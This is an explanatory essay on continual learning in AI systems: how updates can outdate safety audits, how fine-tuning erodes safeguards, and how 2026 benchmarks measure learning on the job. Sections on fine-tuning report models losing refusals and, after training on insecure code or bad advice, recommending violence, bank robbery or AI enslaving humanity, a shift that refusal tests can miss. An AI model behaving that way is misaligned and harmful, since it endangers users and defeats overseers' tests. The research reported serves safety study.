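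In an example from a Lawfare article, an audit before release might find that a model offers little help with building a biological weapon. If the model then learns from its work in a pharmaceutical company, it could slowly acquire abilities that the audit never covered, and rules based on its abilities at release might not account for the change. Its behaviour could shift too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares such a model with employees whose pay depends on billable hours and who become less honest about how they spend their time. A model that learns from whatever its workplace rewards could drift in the same way, though how far would depend on the limits its developer places on updates. Frozen weights also protect a model from hostile groups of users, who could otherwise teach it to be racist.

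### How narrow training changes broad behaviour

These arguments are about what might happen, while the experimental evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further, on a smaller scale, with one kind of material. Even harmless material can weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that 100 ordinary examples can severely damage them, and software that screens training data for harmful content would not flag those examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the effect after training on school mathematics, the sentiment of short texts, and computer code. It treats the loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, including how to refuse dangerous requests.

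In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how the damage builds up. They trained a small language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 5,000 medical examples, then 5,000 legal examples, then 5,000 coding examples. Their safety score combines how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful it is and how little social bias it shows.

| Training | Safety score | Medical, legal and code tasks | General knowledge |
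|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three fields | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| All three, ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| All three, with elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 | 45.3 |
| All three, with safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| All three, with SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was much better at its new work and almost as good as before on general knowledge, but its safety score had fallen by more than half. A developer who tested only the new skills would have thought the training had succeeded. Elastic weight consolidation and a form of replay, both standard methods for reducing forgetting, recovered only part of the loss.

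SafeAnchor estimates which directions of change in the weights matter most for safety, and removes most of each update's component along those directions. After training on each field, it also tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5 per cent, it briefly trains the model on safety examples until the rate recovers. In 15 rounds of training, the model needed this repair only three times. Guo and colleagues got similar results with a second model, but both models are small and old by current standards.

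Fine-tuning can also produce harmful behaviour that has little to do with forgotten refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also sometimes recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humanity when they asked it unrelated questions. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent before the training. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

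In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code. The affected models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a standard test of refusals could miss the problem.

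*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. One model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed cash quickly. The researchers traced much of the change to a pattern of internal activity that they associate with toxic characters in the model's original training text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

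The effect is broad but varies from question to question, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). It also seems to depend on artificial data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), training models on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause it, but training them on questions and answers that a program had generated from the same documents did. So a model that learned from ordinary office work would not necessarily turn malicious, though it might well lose some of its safeguards.

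These findings support Choi's warning that a small update can invalidate old tests. But a collection of narrow systems has the same problem, because developers often make specialists by fine-tuning on narrow material. They would have to test each new specialist on questions far outside its job, though they could worry less about one that can only answer yes or no to an expense claim than about one that can write anything.

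### Testing and reversing updates

A developer can leave the model people are using unchanged while training a copy, then test the copy, release it to a few users, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. The model still learns over time, but each version stays fixed long enough for someone to examine it. SafeAnchor's checks between medicine, law and code are a small example. A piece on the Dwarkesh Podcast website suggests a similar change to regulation, with monthly or quarterly inspections of AI companies instead of a single test before release.

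Bad updates also seem easier to repair than one might expect. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on harmless examples. After about 200 examples, their tests no longer detected misalignment. The internal pattern they had identified sometimes showed a problem before the model's answers did, so it could serve as an early warning.

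The approach works less well as updates become more frequent and more personal. A company can test one new version a month thoroughly, but probably not a different version for every customer every night. Restoring an old version cannot undo harm the new one has already done, and it erases anything useful the model has learned since. Many safety methods would also need rethinking because they assume a single model that does not change, as *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out.

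Freezing the weights does not fully solve the problem of outdated tests either. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* counts external memory as a form of continual learning, and an assistant with such a memory can pick up a bad habit from its own notes even if its weights haven't changed since testing. The notes are at least easier to read and delete than a change spread across billions of weights.

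Never updating a system also has risks. A program that reads medical scans can pass its tests at one hospital but fail on the scanners at another, which could harm patients there.

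## Does one large training run make lifelong learning unnecessary?

A large language model avoids the main weakness of a collection of narrow systems, because it does not learn each job from scratch. Its developer trains it on text about almost every subject, and the same model can then write minutes, check an expense claim or explain a diagnosis. It stops learning when training ends, but if it can do most of the work people want done, a single large training run may provide the abilities researchers once expected only from a lifetime of learning.

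### Many tasks, learned together

Like the person in Chen and Liu's example, a language model can sort film reviews without labelled examples, because its training text is full of praise and criticism. This supports their premise that a learner needs knowledge from other tasks. But the model learned from all those tasks mixed together, which is joint training on a very large scale, rather than from one task after another. Language models are therefore evidence against the conclusion that a machine must build up its knowledge over a lifetime.

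Only the largest round of training works this way. Andrew Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, points out that developers then train the model in several further stages on very different material. The procedure would fail if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Lampinen thinks it works partly because the models are so large. In wider networks, different tasks tend to change different weights, so they interfere less. Networks with broad early training also forget less than networks without it, and this advantage grows with size. *Transformer* mentions some evidence that larger language models may instead forget more, and fine-tuning badly weakened the safeguards of Guo and colleagues' small model. Forgetting is still a problem, but developers can often manage it.

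Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, yet they don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that experience might suggest. Still, Lampinen does not think continual learning is obviously necessary for any particular goal, and notes that language models have reached new insights in mathematics without learning as efficiently as a mathematician.

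A training run cannot include events that happen after it ends or information that an office has never shared outside. Developers can supply this knowledge without building a model that keeps learning. They mainly do this by putting it in the model's input, storing it in an external memory, or training a new version.

### Learning from the input

Suppose someone gives a language model ten old expense claims with the office's decisions, and an eleventh claim with no decision. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention compares the current position in the text with every earlier one and draws information from the most relevant. The ten old decisions therefore influence the eleventh, although the model's weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020.

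In-context learning often lets a model pick up a writing style or a new notation from a few examples, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can recall old memories and follow a conversation but cannot form new memories.

The model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and several models accept one or two million tokens. Longer windows require a lot of computation because standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of n tokens requires roughly n²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the number of comparisons.

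A model's context window could in principle hold the record of a whole job. An assistant that reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day would take 500 days to fill a window of 15 million. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that longer contexts might be enough for continual learning. For that to work, the model would have to use everything in such a long record well, which is harder than storing it.

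### Notes and new versions

An external memory carries a model's notes from one conversation to the next. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a larger store of documents and copies the relevant passages into the model's input. Coding assistants also use compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of a long session with a summary when its context window is nearly full.

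Notes can preserve facts and decisions indefinitely, but the model loses anything it did not write down, and a note is useless if the model fails to look it up. Some skills are also hard to put into words. As notes accumulate, the context window limits how many the model can read before each task.

Periodic retraining puts new knowledge into the weights instead. A developer can collect examples of successful work and add them to its next model's training data. Every user then benefits, and the model can apply what it learned to new cases without looking anything up. However, retraining is slow and expensive, and a developer cannot put each office's private information into a model that serves everyone.

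*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* makes a related objection. If a company trained each monthly version of its coding assistant on the assistant's best work, the assistant would get better at programming in general. But it still would not know what had happened so far in a particular project, because that knowledge exists only in its current context. This is a good argument against relying on retraining alone, but a retrained model that also kept notes on the project would have at least some of both kinds of knowledge.

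A customer can also have its own small update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the main model and trains a small set of additional weights. *Transformer* compares it to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for a few changes to the recipes but would be a poor way to write a motorcycle repair manual.

In some industries, full retraining is impractical because there is too much data to keep. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied maintenance at the engineering company Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered the data over five years. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is good evidence that continual learning can be worth the money when a factory cannot keep its old data, but it does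 not show that continual learning would beat training on all the data together.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on one small language model and found that the substitutes also have different strengths. GEPA, which changes only the model's standing instructions, raised performance on financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the method moved on to biology. SDFT, which changes the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, ended the same sequence at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

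SDFT did worse when facts changed. The researchers updated the model with monthly changes to Wikipedia and tested it on facts that had stayed the same. With SDFT, the model's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GEPA, the model learned more of the new facts than with any other method, and its score on the unchanged ones fell only from 0.32 to 0.26. The ranking could well differ for larger models.

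### Patel's case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that none of these substitutes matches what an employee does. He estimated that he had spent more than 100 hours building tools with language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His larger complaint was that they did not improve, while his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked.

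Patel compares using a language model to a way of teaching the saxophone. A child normally blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In Patel's version, each student gets one attempt. After the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played. Patel argues that a beginner could not play Charlie Parker from these instructions, however carefully the teacher improved them.

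He gives two examples from his own work. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs. They improved after he rewrote a paragraph and explained what was wrong with the model's version, but the model lost this information about his taste when the session ended. When he programmed with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, it often undid improvements that had taken a lot of work to find, because the summaries it made during compaction left out the reasons for the changes.

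Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He expected enormous consequences because copies of one model could pool their experience, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* added an argument based on AI companies' spending on practice environments, which teach models particular skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he argues, then artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI able to automate 95 per cent of knowledge work, is not close.

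This choice is too stark, because a company might teach a model Excel to earn money now, even if it expected a better learner in three years. Patel also grants that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training. His better point is that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a developer could easily train a model to do this. Patel answers that it would not be worth building one training process for a single laboratory's slides, another for the next small task, and so on.

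The biologist's example is convincing as long as people have to build each training process. If a program could build them cheaply, as in Drexler's model of automated development services, the laboratory could get its macrophage detector without a system that learns the way a person does.

Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning in a podcast interview several months after the June essay.

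### Three replies and a prediction

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert (2025), a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, denies that AI will be held back by its inability to learn continually. He considers current models to be general intelligence already, and expects larger systems with better access to context to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". A model that could see every edit Dwarkesh Patel had made would seem to him to have learned his taste. This is plausible for work that leaves a written record, but an editor also learns from meetings and from noticing what makes an audience laugh.

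In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) questions Patel's economic conclusion. He argues that models without continual learning would still transform the economy, because people would reorganise their work around what the models do well. He also proposes simple remedies. Patel could save examples of his edits and put them in the model's input at the start of each session. A programmer could explain an improvement in a comment next to the code, where the assistant will see it before making a change.

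Mowshowitz adds that the saxophone comparison underestimates what a user can do. A user can send the same student back in the same state as often as needed, with new tools and hundreds of thousands of words of instructions. He also says that companies spend years training employees, and that few had put comparable effort into an AI system.

These remedies work best for problems that somebody has noticed. A person still has to save the examples and write the comments, whereas a good employee picks up many things without being told. But Mowshowitz only needs to show that models can be useful enough to change the economy without learning as employees do, and his case for that is persuasive. It leaves open the stronger claim that a system must learn over time to do the full range of human work.

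Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to Patel's account of learning in a comment on the essay. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt sees both as differences of degree that are shrinking. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's editing problems. If he is right, the missing ability may require better versions of existing methods rather than a new kind of machine.

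According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Research published in 2026 gives little sign that this happened. In May, Lampinen still considered cumulative learning the weakest part of language models' continual learning. In July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reported that no method handled every kind of change. With less than a month of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if a satisfying solution means a model that learns a job as a person does. It is closer to the truth if good notes and frequent new versions count, but then it is also much less bold. Patel was more cautious in December 2025, when he expected a company to release an early form of continual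 learning in 2026 and human-level learning to take another five to ten years.

### Can a frozen model learn something truly new?

In his reply, Lambert assumes that a model can learn what it needs from the text in its context window. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this works for large bodies of new knowledge. His standard example of real learning is a program that starts out playing an Atari game with random moves and, after millions of changes to its weights, plays well without ever seeing an expert play.

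Suppose a developer trains a language-model-style network to predict every move a game-playing program makes as it improves, and then freezes the network. The frozen network can probably copy a beginner or an expert at that game. If the two then play an unfamiliar game, the original program will change its weights millions of times and improve. To keep up, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of those changes with fixed weights, which means running a second learning program inside its temporary calculations. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually find the right one. Byrnes argues that a real network cannot do this in practice, although he accepts that in-context learning may imitate a small number of weight changes.

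He draws the same conclusion about language models, which learn mainly by predicting what people write. They can imitate someone who has just taken a course in a well-documented subject, but he does not expect them to imitate the years-long process of developing a new one.

Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed (the mathematics of vectors and matrices), along with everything that depends on it. The model then gets linear algebra textbooks in its context window and has to solve hard problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Ideas in the subject build on one another, so a student has to understand matrices before eigenvectors. A human student's brain changes over weeks of study until the early ideas feel obvious, but the model uses the same weights each time it produces a token and has only a fixed number of layers in which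 to make sense of the books.

A critic might reply that the model can write its own explanation of matrices and use it to understand eigenvectors. Developers could also reward it for writing explanations that help it later. Byrnes answers that such an explanation is only one more page of the textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch at every step. His point about the fixed number of layers is correct for a single step, but a model that writes down its intermediate results and reads them back can carry out a much longer chain of reasoning. An experiment could test whether a model can learn a whole field this way, but nobody seems to have run it.

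*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* offers some indirect evidence from an experiment in which models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in their context. With ordinary in-context learning, a model lost much of its ability in Manchu once Kalamang was introduced. So the models could learn something unfamiliar from text, but they had trouble accumulating several such skills. A new language is also an easier test than a new science, since it has much in common with languages the model has already learned.

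Supporters of what some call prosaic continual learning reply that most jobs don't require inventing a new science. An assistant needs to know who approves contracts and what went wrong last time, and it can write this down. Suppose its context window holds a million tokens, and it reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. With a tenth as many notes, it takes 500 days. By then, the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them.

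Developers could also train models to take better notes. After a model finishes a task, a fresh copy would receive its notes and attempt several other tasks, some similar and some unrelated. The developer would reward the first model for how well the copy did, with a small penalty for long notes. This training should help because good notes are hard to write. The model has to work out which parts of what it knows came from the task, since a copy would lack them.

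Byrnes's argument applies most clearly to a group of AI systems that spend a century cut off from the world and have to invent new sciences, and the case for notes to an office assistant in its second year. The two views disagree about jobs in between, such as research, in which a worker both uses existing ideas and develops new ones.

### A world bigger than the learner

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that any machine would have reason never to stop learning, because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. As Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises it, the world is far more complex than any learner or simulation of it. Everything a learner knows is therefore an approximation that it has to keep revising.

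Suppose that each month either the legal team or the purchasing team approves all of an office's contracts, depending on which is less busy. Each team is equally likely to get the job, and nobody announces the choice. An assistant forwards 20 contracts a month and finds out after each one whether it picked the right team. If it follows a schedule fixed in advance, such as always choosing the legal team, it will be right half the time in the long run. If it sends each contract to whichever team was right last time, it can be wrong only on the first contract of the month, so it will get an average of 19.5 out of 20 right, or 97.5 per cent.

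A learner with limited memory can benefit from continued learning even if the world never changes. Suppose there are 1,000 suppliers, each of whose contracts always go to the same one of the two teams. In any three-month period, 100 suppliers chosen at random send ten contracts each. The assistant can remember the right team for only 100 suppliers. If it fills its memory once and never updates it, it will know the right team for about ten of the active suppliers and have to guess for the other 90, so it will be right about 55 per cent of the time. If it keeps replacing old entries with new ones, it will have to guess only on each supplier's first contract in the period and will be right at least 95 per cent of the time.

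More memory could weaken the argument. In the second example, a frozen memory with room for all 1,000 suppliers would make no mistakes. A very large language model is an attempt to get closer to that. The big world hypothesis holds that no model will ever have room for everything in the world, which is hard to dispute. But a model may still be big enough for a particular job, and the hypothesis does not imply that the remaining mistakes will always matter.

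In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), David Abel and colleagues formally define what it means for an agent never to stop learning. They start with a set of basic behaviours and treat learning as a search among them. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it follows one of these behaviours forever. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it keep searching indefinitely.

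In the first office example, suppose the basic behaviours are "always send contracts to the legal team" and "always send them to purchasing". The best assistants never settle on either, so the problem fits the definition. But if the basic behaviours also include "repeat whatever worked last time", an assistant that follows this rule counts as having settled on one behaviour from the start, even though it acts exactly as it did before.

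Likewise, a frozen language model that reads its own notes counts as a learner if we take its basic behaviours to be particular ways of doing the job, but not if "read the notes and act on them" is a basic behaviour. Sutton's argument therefore gives a good reason for a system to keep adapting, but it does not show that its weights must change.

### Models that change their weights during use

Several research groups are trying to let experience change a model's weights while people use it. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small neural network that acts as a long-term memory. As the model reads, it turns each piece of text into a key and a value, roughly a question and its answer. The memory network tries to produce the value when given the key. A large error means the text was surprising, so the network changes its weights more:

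S = η × (previous S) − θ × (slope of the error)

New weights = (1 − α) × old weights + S

θ sets how strongly a surprise changes the memory, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how much old memories fade. The slope of the error is how much the error would change if each weight moved slightly. During its original training, the model learns how to set θ, η and α for different kinds of text. The main part of the model stays frozen.

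Google researchers extended the idea in Nested Learning, published in November 2025. In Hope, a model built on this approach, some layers update often and others rarely. The fast layers can adapt to new text, while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. In the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang, a version with three update speeds kept almost all of its ability in the first language.

Sparse memory fine-tuning limits the changes in another way. The model has many memory slots but uses only a few for any given input. Training on new material changes only the slots used for that material, so facts stored in other slots should survive. NVIDIA describes another method, TTT-E2E, which trains a model on long texts as it reads them. NVIDIA reports that, in models with three billion weights, the method kept improving as the texts grew longer.

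The published versions of these systems are small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, while Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Cost is another obstacle. A company saves money by running many customers' requests through the same weights at the same time, and it loses much of this saving if each customer's model has different weights.

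Remembering a long text is also different from getting better at a job. Titans and Hope did well at finding facts scattered through millions of tokens, which would help an assistant remember what a customer wrote last year, but not necessarily handle customers better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a related method, In-place TTT, which changes the model's weights for each input and then resets them. As expected given the resets, the method did not build up new skills over a series of tasks.

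Liu told *Transformer* that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough, because the idea already existed and it probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the training data, and designers still need careful rules for which parts of the model to update and when. These doubts seem justified, because Google's tests did not measure whether a model could learn on the job in the way Liu proposes. Forgetting less would still be useful. When an investor asked whether the work might be enough for continual learning, Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on Nested Learning, said that it might be, "but I doubt that".

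### From research topic to business plan

In 2018, Chen and Liu complained that few researchers worked on lifelong learning, but by 2026 people were founding companies to pursue it. In July, Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, and started Oak Lab with Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, describes Oak Lab's goal as AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, writes that the company hopes to achieve this one day.

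Sutton believes the rest of the field misunderstands learning. In the Sequoia interview, he said people would once have found the phrase "continual learning" odd, because all learning is continual. He thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab wants its agents to learn from their own experience instead of from people, and it eventually aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and stays coherent.

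Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, the method he developed with Dohare and colleagues. Their published experiments tested the method only against loss of plasticity, so they do not show that these ideas cure forgetting.

Engram, another new company, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows the business as well as someone who has worked there for several years. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* introduces its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin. Lin led the research on sparse memory fine-tuning. Engram's plan is a direct alternative to notes, but the company would have to overcome the cost of running different weights for each customer.

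If every copy of a model learned from its work and shared the results, the company with the most customers might have the fastest-improving model and attract still more customers. Patel doubts that this would give one company a lasting lead. He expects the first versions to be limited and rivals to copy them quickly. He also expects additional experience to become less useful, because the first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

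## Do current AI systems get better with experience?

Patel and his critics based their arguments about learning on the job largely on their own use of language models. In 2026, several research groups began to measure it. The first results were mostly discouraging, but they soon went out of date. On one test, the leading models showed no sign of learning in July, but late in the year newer models almost matched people.

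### Why a high score is not evidence of learning

An ordinary benchmark, or standard test, gives a model a set of unrelated problems and resets it after each one, so the score measures only what the model could already do. Even if the model keeps its memory between problems, its score alone doesn't show whether it has learned. A model that scores 70 on the fortieth problem may have learned from the first 39, or it may have been able to score 70 from the start. A rising score could just mean that the later problems were easier.

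Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system on the same problems in two ways. In one run, the system kept its experience of earlier problems, including the feedback on its answers. In the other, it started fresh every time. The difference is the gain:

Gain = score with earlier experience − score without it

Anything that makes a problem easy or hard for a particular system affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. In this invented example, two assistants answer customers' questions about a shop's refund rules and are scored out of 100.

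| | Starting fresh | With earlier experience | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 84 | 4 | 20% |
| Assistant B | 40 | 64 | 24 | 40% |

Assistant A is the stronger model, and the shop should probably hire it. But B learned more from its work. The last column divides each gain by the room the assistant had to improve, which was 20 points for A and 60 for B. Without this step, a system that started near the top would look like a poor learner simply because it had little left to gain. Asawa and colleagues call the result normalised gain:

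Normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (highest possible score − average score without)

They found a real case much like the invented one. Two of their systems kept written notes, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale where 0 is GPT-5.4 with no memory and 100 is the maximum, the GPT-5.4 system scored 8.0 and the Claude system 3.5. But the Claude system had the larger normalised gain, at 18.2 per cent compared with 7.8 per cent for the GPT-5.4 system. The two scores are too close to rank with confidence, but the difference in gain is well outside the margin of error.

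We can't tell what a system learned just from a gain in its performance. Tablan and colleagues' bank assistant would show a large gain, but much of it may be recall. To measure more than recall, a test needs new problems that have something in common with the old ones.

### Six jobs with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench has 301 such problems in six sequences. The systems fix faults in one large program, map radio transmitters, estimate patients' survival from medical studies, query a database, play poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecast furniture sales. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can learn by working through the problems. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

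In the database sequence, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. A system that has worked out the naming scheme needs far fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

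Memory helps more directly in the radio sequence. The system receives 90 scans and must report every channel in use, but transmitters often go silent for long periods. A system that uses only the current scan will miss the silent ones.

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of keeping experience. The simplest leaves the whole history in the model's context window. With a notepad, the model rewrites its notes at every step. Mem0 extracts individual memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. They also tested two coding assistants, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, which summarise their older history. The table shows normalised gain in per cent, with 95 per cent margins where available.

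| How the system keeps its experience | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 |
| Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | not tested |
| Coding assistant with summaries | 14.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 |
| ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | not tested |
| Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 18.2 ± 3.4 |

The best system achieved only 25.4 per cent of the improvement open to it. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this clearly for ACE, which also cost more than three times as much to run as keeping the whole history with the same model. They support it much less clearly for Mem0, which had practically the same gain as keeping the whole history. The leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has somewhat different figures and puts Mem0 ahead, with 22.4 per cent to 18.9.

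The short sequences also favour keeping everything. The longest has 120 problems, and most have fewer than 50. An assistant that worked for years would fill its context window and have to depend on notes, so the notes' poor results would matter more.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history, improved clearly at forecasting sales and mapping transmitters. In the database sequence, experience mostly helped it avoid the complete failures that were common when it started fresh. It learned very little about the program, the poker opponent or the medical studies. Experts had confirmed that the medical studies contained a pattern worth learning, but none of the systems found it, and coincidences in the data seem to have misled them. The systems also often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

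Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into stability and plasticity, which have long been known to conflict. They measured stability on the first problem after a change, such as the new table names, when the system could rely only on older knowledge. They measured plasticity on the problems that followed, when it could also learn from feedback on the new situation. Claude with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well. GPT-5.4 with its whole history adapted after each change but had almost no stability, because what it had learned before gave it little help. AgentCL, a related test by Shu and colleagues, uses controlled sequences of coding, research and language problems, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). It tests memory and whether an agent, a model that acts through software tools, can combine what it learned from different tasks.

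These results describe models from the first half of 2026. In late November, Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems. None of those systems changed its weights, so the benchmark has not yet tested the methods that companies such as Engram are pursuing. Snorkel AI is also still working on human scores for some of the tasks, and without them it is hard to judge whether a 25 per cent gain is poor or respectable.

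### Practising a board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does have human scores for its own test, EBR-bench. The test uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, chosen partly because it is too obscure for models to have learned in training. An agent repeatedly plays the game's opening section, which has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent can take notes, and it is told that only its last games count, so it can use the others to experiment.

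Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports results from July for three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each played up to 30 games, and their scores stayed roughly flat. All three remained far below an experienced player who had achieved 20 objectives. Newer models did better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

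Two weaknesses explain much of this. First, the models took too much damage. Damage, called fatigue in the game, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and had fewer than eight rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round. Second, the models experimented too little. Players choose their deck before each game, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 basic types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games.

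When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. This suggests that the models had trouble acting on good notes as well as writing them. A more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI has since improved the test. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a learning score similar to gain. The score is an agent's better result from its last two games, after eight practice games, minus the same model's better result from two games without practice. In July, these scores were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

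Late in the year, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. The models could remember earlier games only through notes and the summaries they made when their context filled up, and their weights did not change. This is good evidence that a frozen model can get better at an unfamiliar job by doing it, and it supports Lambert's expectation that better models with access to their own history would learn much as people do.

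The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI recruited 15 players, mostly through the benchmark creators' contacts, and 13 finished. Because a person is new to the game only once, Epoch AI measured human learning by comparing each player's last two games with the first two. The players knew the early games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their improvement. Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records.

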